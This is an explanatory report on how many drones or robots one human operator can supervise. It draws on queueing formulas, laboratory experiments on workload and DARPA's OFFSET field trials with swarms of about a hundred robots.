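Saephan and Sadler also cite a lower limit, since performance seems to suffer when operators are busy less than 40 percent of the time. The comfortable range in the example would then be 16 to 28 drones. They are unsure whether the 40 to 70 percent range applies to pilots with several aircraft, and suggest that the best level may depend heavily on the task. The 70 percent ceiling is best used as a rule of thumb. It gives good reason to doubt a plan that keeps operators busy 95 percent of the time, but is too rough to justify choosing 28 drones over 30.

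### Adding waiting time to fan-out

The original fan-out formula has no place for drones that are waiting. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add one:

fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Waiting time here is the time a drone spends in the queue while the operator helps others, plus the time before the operator notices that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell attribute the second delay to a loss of situation awareness.

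Queueing alone lowers the limit in the example from 40 drones to about 20. With 20 drones the average wait is 30 seconds, so the formula divides 1,170 by 60 and adds one, giving 20.5. The waiting time that goes into the formula itself depends on the number of drones. Using the 70-second wait for 28 drones gives a result of about 13, which shows only that 28 is too many by this standard.

The corrected formula sets a stricter standard than the 70 percent ceiling. It gives the group size at which, on average, one drone at a time is waiting for help or getting it. At 28 drones, the average is a little over two. A search could probably tolerate that, because the other 26 drones would still be searching. For drones escorting a ship, two gaps in the screen might be too many.

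Drones can lose more time to problems the operator hasn't noticed than to waiting in the queue. Cummings and Mitchell tested their formula on 12 people, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking air defences. Unnoticed problems wasted an average of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds for queueing. An operator might forget to fire at a target and leave the aircraft circling, or let it fly into a danger zone. The operators were not doing anything else during these lapses, so the time would have appeared as spare capacity in a measure of utilisation. A planner who added drones to use that capacity would probably make the problem worse.

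Including both kinds of wait cut the predicted number of aircraft by between 36 and 67 percent, depending on which software the operators had. If the same cuts applied to the example, fan-out would fall from 40 to between 13 and 26. The smallest cut, 36 percent, came with the most automated version, which put the human on the loop. The software armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed the action within 30 seconds.

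Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages are rough. Cummings and Mitchell also warn against applying specific results to other tasks, and describe the corrected fan-out as an upper limit, not a prediction of how many vehicles someone could actually control. The finding that people overlook drones that need help is more useful than the exact size of the reduction.

### When the requests come together

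All these calculations assume that the drones' requests for help are independent, meaning that one request does not make another more likely. If a hundred drones each send a request once every 20 minutes, about 25 requests would arrive every five minutes on average. That is already more than one person can handle, and the problem is much worse if something affects all the drones at once.

If a storm or a software fault makes all 100 drones need help within the same five minutes, the operator can handle ten requests properly in that time and leave 90 waiting, or spend three seconds on each. Clearing the whole backlog at the normal rate would take 50 minutes, and by then the first drones would need help again. Even the 28 drones that the 70 percent ceiling allows would produce 14 minutes of work if they all needed help at once.

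Planners cannot predict such a peak from average utilisation. Saephan and Sadler found that, among simulated sessions with the same number of aircraft, those with lower utilisation often had longer peak queues, because the calls came in bunches with quiet periods between them. For a war, planners need to know how many requests could arrive in the busiest five minutes as well as in an average hour.

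Software can help by putting the most urgent requests first, but only if it ranks them well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of software that sends the operator to whichever robot is making the least progress. If one robot has a broken wheel, the software will keep sending the operator back to it, even though the operator should abandon it. An operator with a hundred requests and time for ten depends almost entirely on the ranking and has no time to check it.

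### Two ways to bring 250 percent down to 25

One way to make a hundred drones manageable is to group them. If each request covers ten drones, a hundred drones produce ten requests every 20 minutes. Those requests take five minutes to handle, so utilisation falls from 250 percent to 25 percent, and the average wait is ten seconds. However, the operator now spends 30 seconds on each group of ten, or three seconds per drone, which is the same as in the rush of 100 requests.

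Three seconds per drone can be enough if the ten drones are doing the same thing in the same place, such as flying home around a storm, because the operator makes one decision for all of them. If the ten drones have found ten different boats, the operator has to make ten decisions in 30 seconds. It is doubtful whether anyone could properly approve a group of strikes that way, and the answer depends on law and judgment as well as time.

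The other way is to have the software resolve nine requests out of ten. Each drone then sends the operator a request once every 200 minutes, and a hundred drones again take up 25 percent of the operator's time. The operator can spend a full 30 seconds on each of these requests, but nobody looks at the ones the software resolves. This works well if the software correctly identifies the difficult requests, but if it sometimes classifies a difficult one as easy, the operator will never see the mistake.

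The arithmetic makes the Chinese claim of one soldier for more than 200 drones less surprising. Supervising 200 drones in groups of ten would take up half of one person's time, while supervising them as a single group would take up 2.5 percent, the same as one drone. The size of the groups and the share of requests that the software settles alone are better indicators of how much supervision is needed than the number of drones.

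### How effort grows with the size of the swarm

How adding drones affects the operator's effort depends on the job. In *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, Sycara and Lewis describe how that effort grows with the number of robots, n. They use a notation from computer science, normally used to describe how the time a calculation takes grows with the amount of data.

Some of the operator's effort stays constant however many drones there are, which is written as O(1). An example is drawing a search area on a map for drones that can divide it among themselves. Other effort, such as approving targets, grows in proportion to the number of drones, or O(n). If twice as many drones find targets, the operator has twice as many approvals to make.

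The operator's effort grows faster than the number of robots, written O(>n), when the operator has to coordinate them personally. Sycara and Lewis describe two robots pushing a box. When one pushes its corner forward, the box turns, so the operator has to move the other robot to straighten it and then return to the first. Timing several drones to strike together is a military version of the same problem, because a delay to one can mean new routes for all the others.

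The table below shows how much the operator's time on the three kinds of work can differ. It assumes that every 20 minutes the operator spends either 30 seconds on a single order for the whole group, 30 seconds on each drone, or one second checking each possible pair of drones for a conflict.

| Work every 20 minutes | 10 drones | 100 drones | 200 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds for the whole group | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
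| 30 seconds for each drone | 25% | 250% | 500% |
| One second for each pair | 4% | 410% | 1,660% |

Ten drones make only 45 pairs, so checking pairs looks like the easier job, but a hundred drones make 4,950. A method of control can therefore seem manageable in a trial with a few drones and be unworkable for a large swarm. Sycara and Lewis concluded from earlier experiments that this third kind of control is likely to be extremely difficult even for small groups.

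Swarm designers try to keep the operator's effort constant by having the robots coordinate among themselves. *Human Interaction with Robot Swarms* (Kolling, Walker and colleagues, 2015) describes swarms in which each robot follows simple rules about itself and its neighbours, such as keeping a certain distance. The group's behaviour emerges from those rules, so nobody has to give each robot a plan, and the swarm can grow or lose members without creating much more work for the operator.

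But when the effort is constant, the operator has few commands to choose from. Sycara and Lewis note that the designers of such swarms largely settle the robots' behaviour in advance, which makes it hard for an operator to change later. One command may be enough to make a swarm search an area or hold a formation, but it may not be enough to keep the swarm away from one ferry among 30 ships unless somebody prepared for that.

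Kolling and colleagues also list reasons for having an operator, who can spot and correct the software's shortcomings, use information that the robots don't have, and change the goals of the mission. Changing the goals may take one order, but spotting shortcomings can mean looking at individual drones, so the effort may grow with their number. A real mission mixes several kinds of work, and the kind that grows fastest eventually sets the limit. On the imagined patrol, identifying boats grows fastest and fills the operator's hour at 20 drones, so better software for dividing up the sea would not raise the limit.

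### Handling times and the cost of switching

The example assumes that a request takes 30 seconds on average, however many drones there are. Olsen and Goodrich expect it to take longer as the group grows, partly because the operator has to find the right robot among more of them. If each drone on the screen adds a quarter of a second to every request, a request takes 37 seconds with 28 drones, and utilisation is 86 percent instead of 70. The operator could then supervise only 23 drones without exceeding the ceiling.

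Operators can also speed up when they have more to do. In the recordings that Saephan and Sadler used, radio calls were shorter when pilots had 12 aircraft than when they had four, though only by about a second. Sycara and Lewis point out that an operator can spend more time on each robot in quiet periods, so that it needs less help later, and less time in busy ones. They cite studies in which performance per robot declined smoothly as the group grew, with no sudden drop at the fan-out limit. An operator with 45 drones in the example would therefore probably give each drone a little less attention and get slightly worse performance from it, rather than lose control of them all. A commander would find this gradual decline harder to notice than a complete loss of control.

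Being busy can also slow an operator's response to new problems. In an experiment with 74 people, Donmez, Nehme and Cummings (2010, *Modeling Workload Impact in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control*) found that vehicles waited longer for attention when their operators were busy more of the time. Adding this link to a computer model improved its fit to the data and its predictions for different teams of vehicles. A model without the link is likely to overestimate how well busy operators perform.

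Switching between drones also takes time, because the operator has to work out where the new drone is and what it was doing. Saephan and Sadler set this time to zero and acknowledge that this is unrealistic. If an operator with 28 drones needs ten seconds to get their bearings before each 30-second task, utilisation rises from 70 to 93 percent, and the average wait rises from 70 seconds to more than nine minutes. To stay within the ceiling, the operator could have only 21 drones.

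Those ten seconds are extra only if the original 30 didn't already include them. Olsen and Goodrich count the time it takes to understand a robot's situation as part of interaction effort. They think this time is probably the largest contributor to the upper limit on fan-out, whatever the robots can do. A company that timed only the clicks and orders would leave it out and report a higher fan-out for the same system. This time is also hard to measure separately. Cummings and Mitchell could tell from the cursor which aircraft a person had selected, but not when that person had finished understanding the situation.

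Software that chooses the next drone does not necessarily help. In an experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe, operators did worse when the screen showed one robot's request at a time, in order of arrival, than when it showed the whole list. The failures were all alike and took equally long to repair, so in theory the order should have made no difference. In *Task Switching and Cognitively Compatible guidance for Control of Multiple Robots*, Lewis, Chien and colleagues examined a similar case, in which advice on which robot to help next failed to improve results even though it was based on a better strategy. They argue that good advice can fail because people have difficulty following it in the form they receive it.

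## What have laboratory experiments found about people supervising several vehicles?

In simulators, people have managed from two to about 17 vehicles before their performance suffered, depending mostly on what they had to do with each one. Operators who only watched for faults managed the most, while those who had to follow separate scenes on several cameras managed two or three at best. Most of the experiments used 24 vehicles or fewer, so they cannot directly test the Chinese figures of 96 and 200, but they show which kinds of work use up an operator's attention first.

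### From one aircraft to four

In a 2002 experiment by Ruff, Narayanan and Draper, one person attacked targets with one, two or four simulated aircraft. The researchers also varied how much the software did. At the lowest level, operators did everything by hand. Under "management by consent" (human in the loop), the software proposed each action and the operator had to approve it. Under "management by exception" (human on the loop), the software acted unless the operator intervened.

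Management by consent worked best overall, according to *Supervisory Control of Unmanned Vehicles*, a review for the US Army Research Laboratory (Chen, Barnes and Harper-Sciarini, 2010). With it, operators destroyed more targets per missile, their aircraft took less damage, and they had better situation awareness than at either of the other levels of automation. Situation awareness fell at every level as the number of aircraft rose, most sharply under manual control.

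Operators who had to approve the software's proposals worked harder when it was right 95 percent of the time instead of always, because they double-checked the proposals. Their trust in the software also fell as they supervised more aircraft, whereas it had risen when the software was perfect.

In a 2004 follow-up by the same group, however, management by consent made no significant difference to the results. Participants had two or four aircraft, and the software proposed new routes and identified targets, but they rarely used its help. Under management by exception, they felt busier as time pressure rose, though the researchers had expected that method to relieve them. A result about one kind of automation may therefore not hold for a different task, even with the same number of aircraft.

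### Twelve missiles, but only five combat aircraft

In Cummings and Guerlain's 2007 experiment, people redirected 8, 12 or 16 simulated cruise missiles in flight while answering chat messages. The missiles steered and navigated by themselves, so participants only had to choose which one to send to a new target. Under time pressure, they often chose a missile that was good enough instead of looking for the best one.

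In later accounts of the experiment, Chen and colleagues put the limit at 16 missiles, while *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* puts it at 12. The lower figure is safer because Cummings was an author of both that paper and the experiment. The most likely explanation for the difference is that people coped with 12 missiles and began to fail at 16.

Cummings, in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, describes using chat messages in the missile simulator to measure how busy and how aware operators were, since Navy ships already communicated by chat. Chen and colleagues note that the messages drew operators' attention away from the missiles and left them less aware when they returned. Operators in a war would face similar interruptions, so a test without any would probably overestimate how many missiles they could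 handle.

Missiles on a one-way flight need little supervision, because they have neither the time nor the fuel for many changes of plan. For uncrewed combat aircraft attacking air defences, Cummings's group estimated a limit of about five per operator. The group combined experiments on people with a computer model that penalised fuel use, missed targets and delays from slow decisions. Performance was best with two to four aircraft. Operators did well with any level of software support when the pace was slow, but their performance fell when they were busy.

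Nearly all the early studies used vehicles of a single type. Cummings's group later studied mixed teams, including in the 74-person experiment where vehicles waited longer when their operators were busier. In a 2010 study, the group had software revise a mixed team's plan at three different rates. Rapid replanning could overload the operator and make the whole team perform worse, according to Porat, Oron-Gilad and colleagues (2016), in *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems*. This is probably because the operator had to read and judge every new plan.

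Simulators can now more closely match the mix of drones that American planners want in the strait. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed one called RESCHU. Mobility Engineering's *Queuing Model for Supervisory Control of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles* describes a version in which one person directs aircraft, boats and underwater vehicles while protecting an asset and dealing with several enemies at once.

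### Eight search robots did better than twelve

Giving one person more robots can reduce how much they accomplish. In *How Search and its Subtasks Scale in N Robots* (Lee, Velagapudi and colleagues, 2009), participants used 4, 8 or 12 simulated robots to search for victims in a city. In the full version of the task, they plotted the robots' paths and pointed the cameras. They found more victims with eight robots than with four, but fewer with 12 than with eight. Their workload rose with each increase in the number of robots.

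In one simpler version of the task, people only directed the robots to explore as much ground as possible. In another, the robots followed preset paths and people only worked the cameras. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2010), in *Choosing autonomy modes for multirobot search*, used the results to conclude that navigation was the limiting task. They recommended automating it and leaving people to search for and identify targets.

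By contrast, identifying boats took up all of the operator's time on the imagined patrol in the strait. The two results are compatible because a ground robot in a damaged city meets far more obstacles than a drone over open water. The limit of 8 to 12 robots suggested by Lee and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, since software does much more of the steering. Once software handles navigation, identification is likely to be the next task that limits how many vehicles an operator can supervise.

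Trouvain and Wolf found an earlier limit in 2002, when they had people use two, four or eight simulated ground robots to inspect a series of sites. The robots drove to each site and waited there for a person to carry out the inspection. People completed more inspections with four robots than with two, but no more with eight than with four. With four robots, the average robot waited more than twice as long as with two, and people had trouble keeping more than two robots active.

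The number of robots a person can use also depends on the surroundings. Olsen and Wood offered people 18 simulated robots for a target search. With the most capable type of robot and the same software, fan-out (the number of robots a person could use) was as high as nine in an open environment and five in a cluttered one.

### What experienced military operators managed

In a simulated control room, Porat and colleagues tested people who had flown military drones for years. They began with the simplest job, checking the aircraft's health. Five reserve soldiers each watched five aircraft and compared 13 readings per aircraft with a paper checklist. Checking one aircraft took five minutes, and finding the source of a fault took 13 minutes on average. The soldiers were exhausted in less than an hour.

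Better displays helped a great deal. When software marked abnormal readings and one screen showed all the aircraft, operators noticed most faults within about five seconds and managed ten aircraft as well as five. When a single icon on the map summed up each aircraft's health, they managed 15 to 17. With a slightly different display, they had reported feeling that they were losing control once the seventeenth aircraft arrived.

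The researchers then added graphs of how each reading had changed over time. These cut the time needed to find a fault's source to less than five minutes in 95 percent of cases, but the number of aircraft each operator could manage fell to ten. Operators spent longer working out what was wrong and had less time for the other aircraft. A commander who looked only at the number of aircraft per operator would think this display was worse, although it let operators understand much more about each fault.

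The same five men used every version of the display, with at least a month between versions. Some of their improvement may therefore have come from practice.

Controlling the aircraft's missions was much harder than checking their health. In a second study, ten experienced operators each used three aircraft to guard a building, follow a suspicious vehicle and scan a shoreline. Seven of the ten gave up before the four-minute scenarios ended. Porat and colleagues concluded that one operator could control no more than three aircraft in this way, even with extra software tools.

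A second aircraft helped, however, when it worked on the same task as the first. The operators tracking one vehicle through a city kept it locked on camera 42 percent of the time with two linked aircraft, compared with 31 percent with one. The second aircraft positioned itself relative to the first, so the operator had to control only one camera. Several operators used one aircraft for a wide view and the other for a close-up without being told to.

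Three operators sharing three aircraft missed 1 percent of the vehicles entering or leaving a building, while a lone operator with extra software tools missed 3 percent. But the team reported the same vehicle more than once in 25 percent of cases and took 13 minutes to settle into the mission, compared with 8 percent and three and a half minutes for the lone operator. In a crowded strait, duplicate reports could cause one landing craft to be counted twice.

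Porat and colleagues proposed normally giving each operator two aircraft, and three when needed. An operator could supervise up to six if the aircraft were covering related areas.

Newer displays have not removed the limit. In *FleetScape*, Xu, Garcia and colleagues (2026) gave six professional drone pilots a headset that showed a three-dimensional miniature of a city, with up to 15 simulated drones inspecting its buildings. The drones flew themselves, and a pilot could take over one at a time. The pilots could control and supervise 5 to 10 drones while staying aware of what was happening. With more, they stopped following the fleet closely and mostly reacted to problems.

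*A Cyber-Physical-Human System for One-to-Many UAS Operations* describes a similar change in a 2020 experiment. Participants found three drones fairly manageable but had more difficulty with over six, which the study attributes mainly to the growing number of interactions between drones. Grouping the drones into teams helped because participants could then manage each team's behaviour instead of each drone's.

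Reacting to alerts works only for problems that trigger one. In 2006 Chadwick had people supervise one, two or four ground robots that sometimes made moves that were technically correct but wrong for the situation, such as following a poor route. The robots could not recognise these errors, so the operator had to spot them, and this was the part of the job where people's limited attention caused the most trouble. A drone that followed a ferry exactly as its software intended would be making a similar error.

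### What happens when a swarm changes size

Drones join a mission late, break down or leave for other work, so the number an operator supervises may keep changing. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how such changes affect people. They recruited 34 adults online in Britain and the United States and showed them seven-second clips of simulated drones, in four colours, flocking across a map. Between two and four seconds into each clip, one drone vanished. At the end, participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7. Guessing would give the right colour about a quarter of the time.

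Sixteen participants watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones, which either stayed the same size from one clip to the next or changed by two drones. The other 18 watched swarms of 8 to 24, which changed by up to 16. For each swarm size, Hunt and colleagues compared the results after a change with the results when the previous clip had shown a swarm of the same size.

After a small drop in the number of drones, people generally rated their workload at least as high as when the number had stayed the same. For example, they tended to find ten drones at least as demanding after a clip with 12 as after another clip with ten. After a small increase, they generally rated their workload the same or lower. Small changes had little effect on accuracy.

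Larger changes had the opposite pattern. People named the colour correctly less often when the swarm grew by eight drones and more often when it shrank by eight. Changes of 12 seemed to affect accuracy in the same way, but the differences in reported workload disappeared.

Hunt and colleagues think that some mental effort lingers after a larger swarm, and that people ease into a swarm that grows slowly. A simpler explanation for both results is that people may have started from their previous rating and adjusted it too little, so that someone who had just rated 12 drones a 5 also rated 10 drones a 5. The participants' comments don't show which explanation is right. One participant said that a smaller swarm gave their brain "a second to relax", which Hunt and colleagues take as a sign of lingering effort, but it could equally describe relief.

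The researchers also predicted that larger changes would move reported workload further from its usual level. It moved closer instead, but they still count the prediction as supported because they suspect that a big change shocks people into a mental reset. They suggest designers could use large changes to trigger this reset. That might work when a swarm shrinks, since accuracy improved, but it looks unwise when a swarm grows. Large increases lowered accuracy, and some participants said they felt stressed or panicked.

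The evidence is also modest. The conclusions rest on patterns in graphs with error bars, not tests of statistical significance. The experiment measured only how well people keep track of many moving objects, and software could often report a missing drone at once. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that real operators would spend more of their time assigning tasks and dealing with new problems. The seven-second clips were also too short to show how long any lingering effort lasts. Still, the results are a reason not to give operators extra work right after they lose a drone or two.

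### The cost of switching

People respond more slowly and make more mistakes just after they change tasks, though a warning beforehand can reduce these effects. In 2006, Squire and colleagues ran a simulated robot game in which switching tasks delayed operators by several seconds, especially when automation was involved. Switching between attack and defence had a similar effect. When an operator is already busy, a few extra seconds per task can greatly lengthen the time each drone waits for attention.

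People can also miss changes elsewhere when they switch attention. In 2009 Parasuraman and colleagues had people watch video from a drone and a ground robot, while icons for targets they had already found sometimes moved on a map. Participants noticed few of these movements, and even fewer when the ground robot stopped and its status bar flashed. An alert about one vehicle can therefore make an operator miss something about another.

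Switching between tasks seems to hurt an operator's performance more than switching between vehicles. Porat and colleagues compared ways of patrolling a border fence with slow ground vehicles. When two people shared one vehicle, one driving and the other watching, they spotted hazards on the fence in three seconds on average and missed 2 percent of them. One person doing both jobs took nine seconds and missed 5 percent. But one person who only watched the cameras of five vehicles took four and a half seconds and missed 3 percent. Only three people took part in the one-person tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. They still suggest that an operator who only identifies boats from 20 drones might do better than one who also flies and repairs a smaller number.

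Frequent switching between vehicles can accompany better performance. In 2006 Wang and Lewis had people search a building with three robots. People switched between robots more often, and did better, when the robots could cooperate by themselves. The robots kept working unattended, so operators could finish a small task with one and move on to another.

The way the screen switches between drones can also matter. In an early version of the system that Xu and colleagues built, the display turned, zoomed and followed whichever drone the pilot selected. Pilots could take control faster, but they said the movement disrupted their awareness of the wider mission, so the designers replaced it with a gentler one.

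### Feeling busy and performing badly

Researchers usually measure workload by asking people how hard they are working. A common questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index, covers mental, physical and time demands, effort, frustration and how well people think they performed. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), participants rated their workload at 9.7 on a 21-point scale when they guided a swarm with an interface inspired by shepherding and 11.9 when they steered by remote control, a statistically significant difference. Such ratings are useful for comparing the strain that two interfaces cause, but they are a poor guide to how well people did the job.

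Operators can perform worse even when they feel less busy, so one who says that everything is under control may be mistaken. In the 2002 experiment with one to four aircraft, operators reported less workload when the software acted unless they overruled it, but they performed worse and settled for adequate results. In Hunt and colleagues' experiment, sudden large increases in swarm size lowered accuracy, but people reported no more work than usual for a swarm of that size.

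Trouvain and Wolf's participants completed about as many inspections with eight robots as with four, but found the work much more demanding. An operator under that workload might do well for ten minutes but struggle over a whole shift, which a short experiment cannot test.

Supervising more vehicles sometimes harms performance on a secondary task more than on the main one. In a 2006 study by Galster and colleagues, people chose targets for four, six or eight aircraft. They did this almost as well with eight aircraft as with four, but did significantly worse at a secondary monitoring task. Measuring only target selection would not have revealed this decline. The number of targets affected how busy people felt more than the number of aircraft did.

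Reported workload and performance sometimes improve together. In 2009, Marines detected signals faster and found the work easier when Haas and colleagues added sound and vibration to a display for a simulated swarm of 40 aircraft. But one can improve without the other, so researchers have to measure both.

### Why the limits differ

The main results look inconsistent until they appear next to the work that people were doing.

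| Study | What the operator did | Vehicles a person could manage |
|---|---|---|
| Porat and colleagues | Followed separate scenes on camera | Two, or three at most |
| Cummings's group | Attacked air defences with combat aircraft | About 5 |
| Xu and colleagues | Supervised building inspections | 5 to 10 |
| Lee and colleagues | Steered search robots and their cameras | 8 to 12 |
| Cummings and Guerlain | Chose new targets for missiles | 12 |
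| Porat and colleagues | Checked aircraft for faults | 15 to 17 |

More automation generally raises the number of vehicles one person can supervise. *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control* compared nine studies, including one of air traffic control. The limit was four or five vehicles where software gave some help with navigation and asked for approval of its decisions. It reached 8 to 12 only where the software had more freedom to navigate or act without approval. The comparison is approximate because it relies on estimates of the level of automation in other researchers' experiments.

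That extra capacity depends on reliable software. In 2006, Levinthal and Wickens tested people supervising two or four aircraft with alerts that were right either 60 or 90 percent of the time. When the alerts were 60 percent reliable and most of the errors were false alarms, people responded more slowly than when most of the errors were missed targets or when the alerts were 90 percent reliable. Each false alarm also takes time that the operator could have spent on another drone.

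Time pressure can make a small group of drones as demanding as a large one. In the three-aircraft test that seven of ten operators abandoned, eight events occurred in four minutes, or one every 30 seconds. The imagined patrol of 20 drones produces sightings at the same rate. The number of events per minute is therefore often a better guide to workload than the number of drones. Miller's 2004 model similarly predicted that approving weapon releases for 13 aircraft would overload an operator who had no other duties.

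Training probably helps, but it doesn't explain the pattern in the table. Porat and colleagues' operators had two to ten years of experience, and the same kind of person who could check 15 aircraft for faults could not follow three scenes at once. Experience may still matter a great deal within a single task, but measuring how much would require trained and untrained people to do it with the same software.

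Researchers also disagree about what counts as supervising vehicles successfully. In many of the early studies, experts watched the operators and judged whether they performed acceptably. The same experiment can give different limits under different standards. Lee and colleagues' participants found the most victims with eight robots, but each robot contributed most when there were four. Trouvain and Wolf's participants completed the most inspections with four or more robots, but had trouble keeping more than two busy. A commander with plenty of cheap drones might reasonably accept that some sit idle in order to search more of the sea. But if a drone is waiting for someone to decide whether a boat is a target, the length of that wait matters more than the total area searched.

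## What did DARPA's OFFSET trials show about one person and a hundred robots?

In field trials for the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), one trained person gave orders to more than a hundred small robots spread across a mock town. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, monitored two people in this role and estimated that they were overloaded about 3 percent of the time. The trials are much better evidence about ratios near 1:100 than the laboratory experiments, most of which used far fewer vehicles. But software chose and steered most of the robots, the targets were printed codes that a camera could read, and other people handled batteries, safety and repairs.

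### A mock town and two teams

DARPA started the OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET) programme in 2017. The aim was to let small infantry units use large teams of air and ground robots, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021). The U.S. Army's *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* gives the goal as upwards of 250 drones in a city. The alternative was 100 to 250 soldiers or marines "running around with joysticks in their hands, heads down", according to a quotation in MilitaryLeak's *US Army 101st Airborne Division Hosts Final Field Experiment* (2021). *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier project under the same manager, Timothy Chung, in which two people controlled 50 aircraft, a ratio of 1:25.

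Two defence companies, Raytheon BBN and Northrop Grumman, each led a team that built a complete swarm. Raytheon BBN worked with Oregon State University and the software company SIFT. The teams tested their swarms in a series of increasingly large exercises. The final one ran from 3 to 19 November 2021 at Fort Campbell, an Army base on the border of Kentucky and Tennessee, where a training town has 43 buildings in an area of about 350 by 285 metres. Janes reported beforehand that both teams would try to have one operator control more than 200 vehicles.

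The robots had to scout the town, find high-value targets and secure them. The organisers put up 1,901 printed codes, similar to QR codes, to represent fighters, bombs, civilians, medics and pieces of intelligence. Some codes came with a radio beacon that could disable a nearby robot until a "medic" revived it.

### One order for five aircraft

Raytheon's swarm commander directed the whole swarm from an upstairs room and could not see the robots. A virtual-reality headset showed a model of the town, which the commander could enlarge and view from any side. When the commander pointed at a robot, the headset displayed a symbol showing its type, battery level, radio contact and current task.

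Before each mission, the team prepared a plan made up of tactics, group behaviours that a person can order with one command. The commander started the plan, or one phase of it, by pressing a virtual button. One common tactic sent five aircraft to survey a building, four for the walls and one for the roof. The software picked the nearest free aircraft with the right cameras, and each one planned its own route. In the Oregon State University interview *How many robots can a single human supervise?*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback who selects a play and adjusts it to the weather and the other team.

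Adams says that starting a prepared plan did not change the commanders' workload. Their workload rose while they prepared a new tactic and fell once they issued it. The work was much harder when they had to choose robots one by one instead of letting the software choose. One commander called this tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Guiding a ground robot to within two feet of a target could be "painstaking". One mission could therefore include some tasks that took the same effort for any number of robots and others that took more effort with each additional robot.

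### From heartbeat to workload score

Adams and colleagues recorded the two commanders over 12 shifts. Eight took place at Fort Campbell, and rain moved the other four to a hotel conference room with simulated robots. Each commander wore a chest strap that measured heart rate, breathing and posture, and a microphone that picked up the speed, pitch and loudness of their speech. A meter on the table measured noise.

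Every five seconds, software trained on earlier experiments used these readings to estimate the commander's mental, physical, speech and hearing workload. The researchers added a model's estimate of visual workload and combined the five into a score from 0 to 100. They counted 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload. The score does not measure utilisation, so 60 does not mean that the commander was busy 60 percent of the time.

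Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 reached the overload threshold, which is 3.1 percent, although the paper reports 3.2. None was low enough to count as underload. One commander was overloaded in 4.8 percent of scores and the other in 1.7 percent. About every ten minutes, the researchers also asked the commanders to rate their workload, stress and fatigue from 1 to 7.

### The morning of 16 November

The hardest test of a large launch came on the day DARPA hosted important visitors. The team had 91 physical robots ready (81 aircraft and ten ground robots). It aimed to launch them all at once and keep as many as possible moving for the first half-hour. Fifteen minutes before the start, the commander rated their stress at 7 out of 7.

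| Time | What the commander was doing | Workload score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Launching a prepared plan with eight tactics | About 54 |
| 10:01–10:05 | Giving new orders to free blocked robots and launch more | Briefly over 60 |
| 10:07 | Working out which aircraft were still blocked, and why others were returning | Peak of 70.23 |
| 10:17–10:19 | Preparing the next set of orders | Another spike |
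| 10:20–10:25 | Sending out larger groups, which led to more blockages | Over 60 for up to 2 min 10 s at a time |
| 10:43–10:46 | Counting which robots were active, disabled or short of power | Over 60 for 3 min 35 s |
| 10:54–10:55 | Launching aircraft in groups of seven | Over 60 for 30 s |
| 11:19–11:22 | Ordering ground robots, one to four at a time | Mostly below 60 |

In the first 35 minutes, the commander launched 74 of the 91 robots, many more than once, and 16.2 percent of the scores showed overload. After the visitors left, that share fell to 4.7 percent, most of it from the one long episode at 10:43.

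The highest score and the longest overload that morning both came when the commander was trying to find out what state the robots were in. An aircraft flying home might have finished its task or run into a hostile code, and the commander had to work out which. Grouping robots under one order lets the commander send out 60 aircraft with one decision, but it does little for situation awareness, and understanding why 30 have come back may still take many decisions.

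The blockages also show how requests for help can arrive together. After a launch, the commander usually waited for the robots to clear the blockages themselves. With visitors watching, the commander stepped in early, which added to the workload.

Stress may have caused some of the measured overload. It raises heart rate and breathing, which the software partly counted as physical work. Seconds before the launch, the software put the commander's physical workload at 61, although the commander had not been doing anything strenuous. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that stress and fatigue inflated the physical scores. During the long overload at 10:43, the commander's own ratings came to an overall workload of only 39.

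Many of the scores that counted as normal were close to the overload threshold of 60. The average for the first 35 minutes was 54.85, so with a threshold of 55, roughly half of that period would have counted as overload. The threshold of 60 came from earlier work with other tasks, and nobody had tested whether swarm commanders start to make mistakes at that score.

### The network fails on 17 November

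The next day, the same commander had the longest overload of the exercise while almost nothing was flying. The team had planned to use 118 physical robots, but gusts reached 28 miles per hour, so it decided to test two aircraft first. Then the mobile-phone network that linked the robots to the commander kept failing. Each time the team restarted the network, it also had to restart every robot and the software that passed on the commander's orders.

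At 12:38 the commander managed to launch the two test aircraft. From 12:44 to 12:48, the commander's workload score stayed above 60 for 4 minutes and 15 seconds while the team restarted the system with 30 simulated robots and the commander tried to give them orders. Half an hour later the system was working, and the commander had an easier time with more than 100 simulated robots carrying out tasks. The workload scores were then mostly normal.

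At 13:31 the commander launched physical aircraft, but their positions did not update on the display. Almost immediately, aircraft of one older model began crashing, probably because of the wind. Colleagues asked the commander to recall the aircraft, but the commander could not give orders until the data came back several minutes later. Even if the workload score was low, this episode fails two of the tests of meaningful supervision, because the commander lacked information and could not intervene.

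On another shift, the display lagged at least half a minute behind the robots. "We were flying blind", the other commander said, but the team kept giving orders. These were ordinary technical failures, and no enemy was trying to jam the network.

Adams and colleagues stress that the commander was never overloaded for more than a few minutes, because longer overload would be exhausting and make the work less safe. That is a fair point about fatigue, but even a few minutes of overload can matter in a war.

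### Whether the missions succeeded

Adams and colleagues write that the commanders completed their missions, but the study measured only workload, not how many targets the swarm found or missed or how many orders were mistakes. In the laboratory, people sometimes performed worse without feeling busier, so a normal workload is weak evidence that someone is doing the job well.

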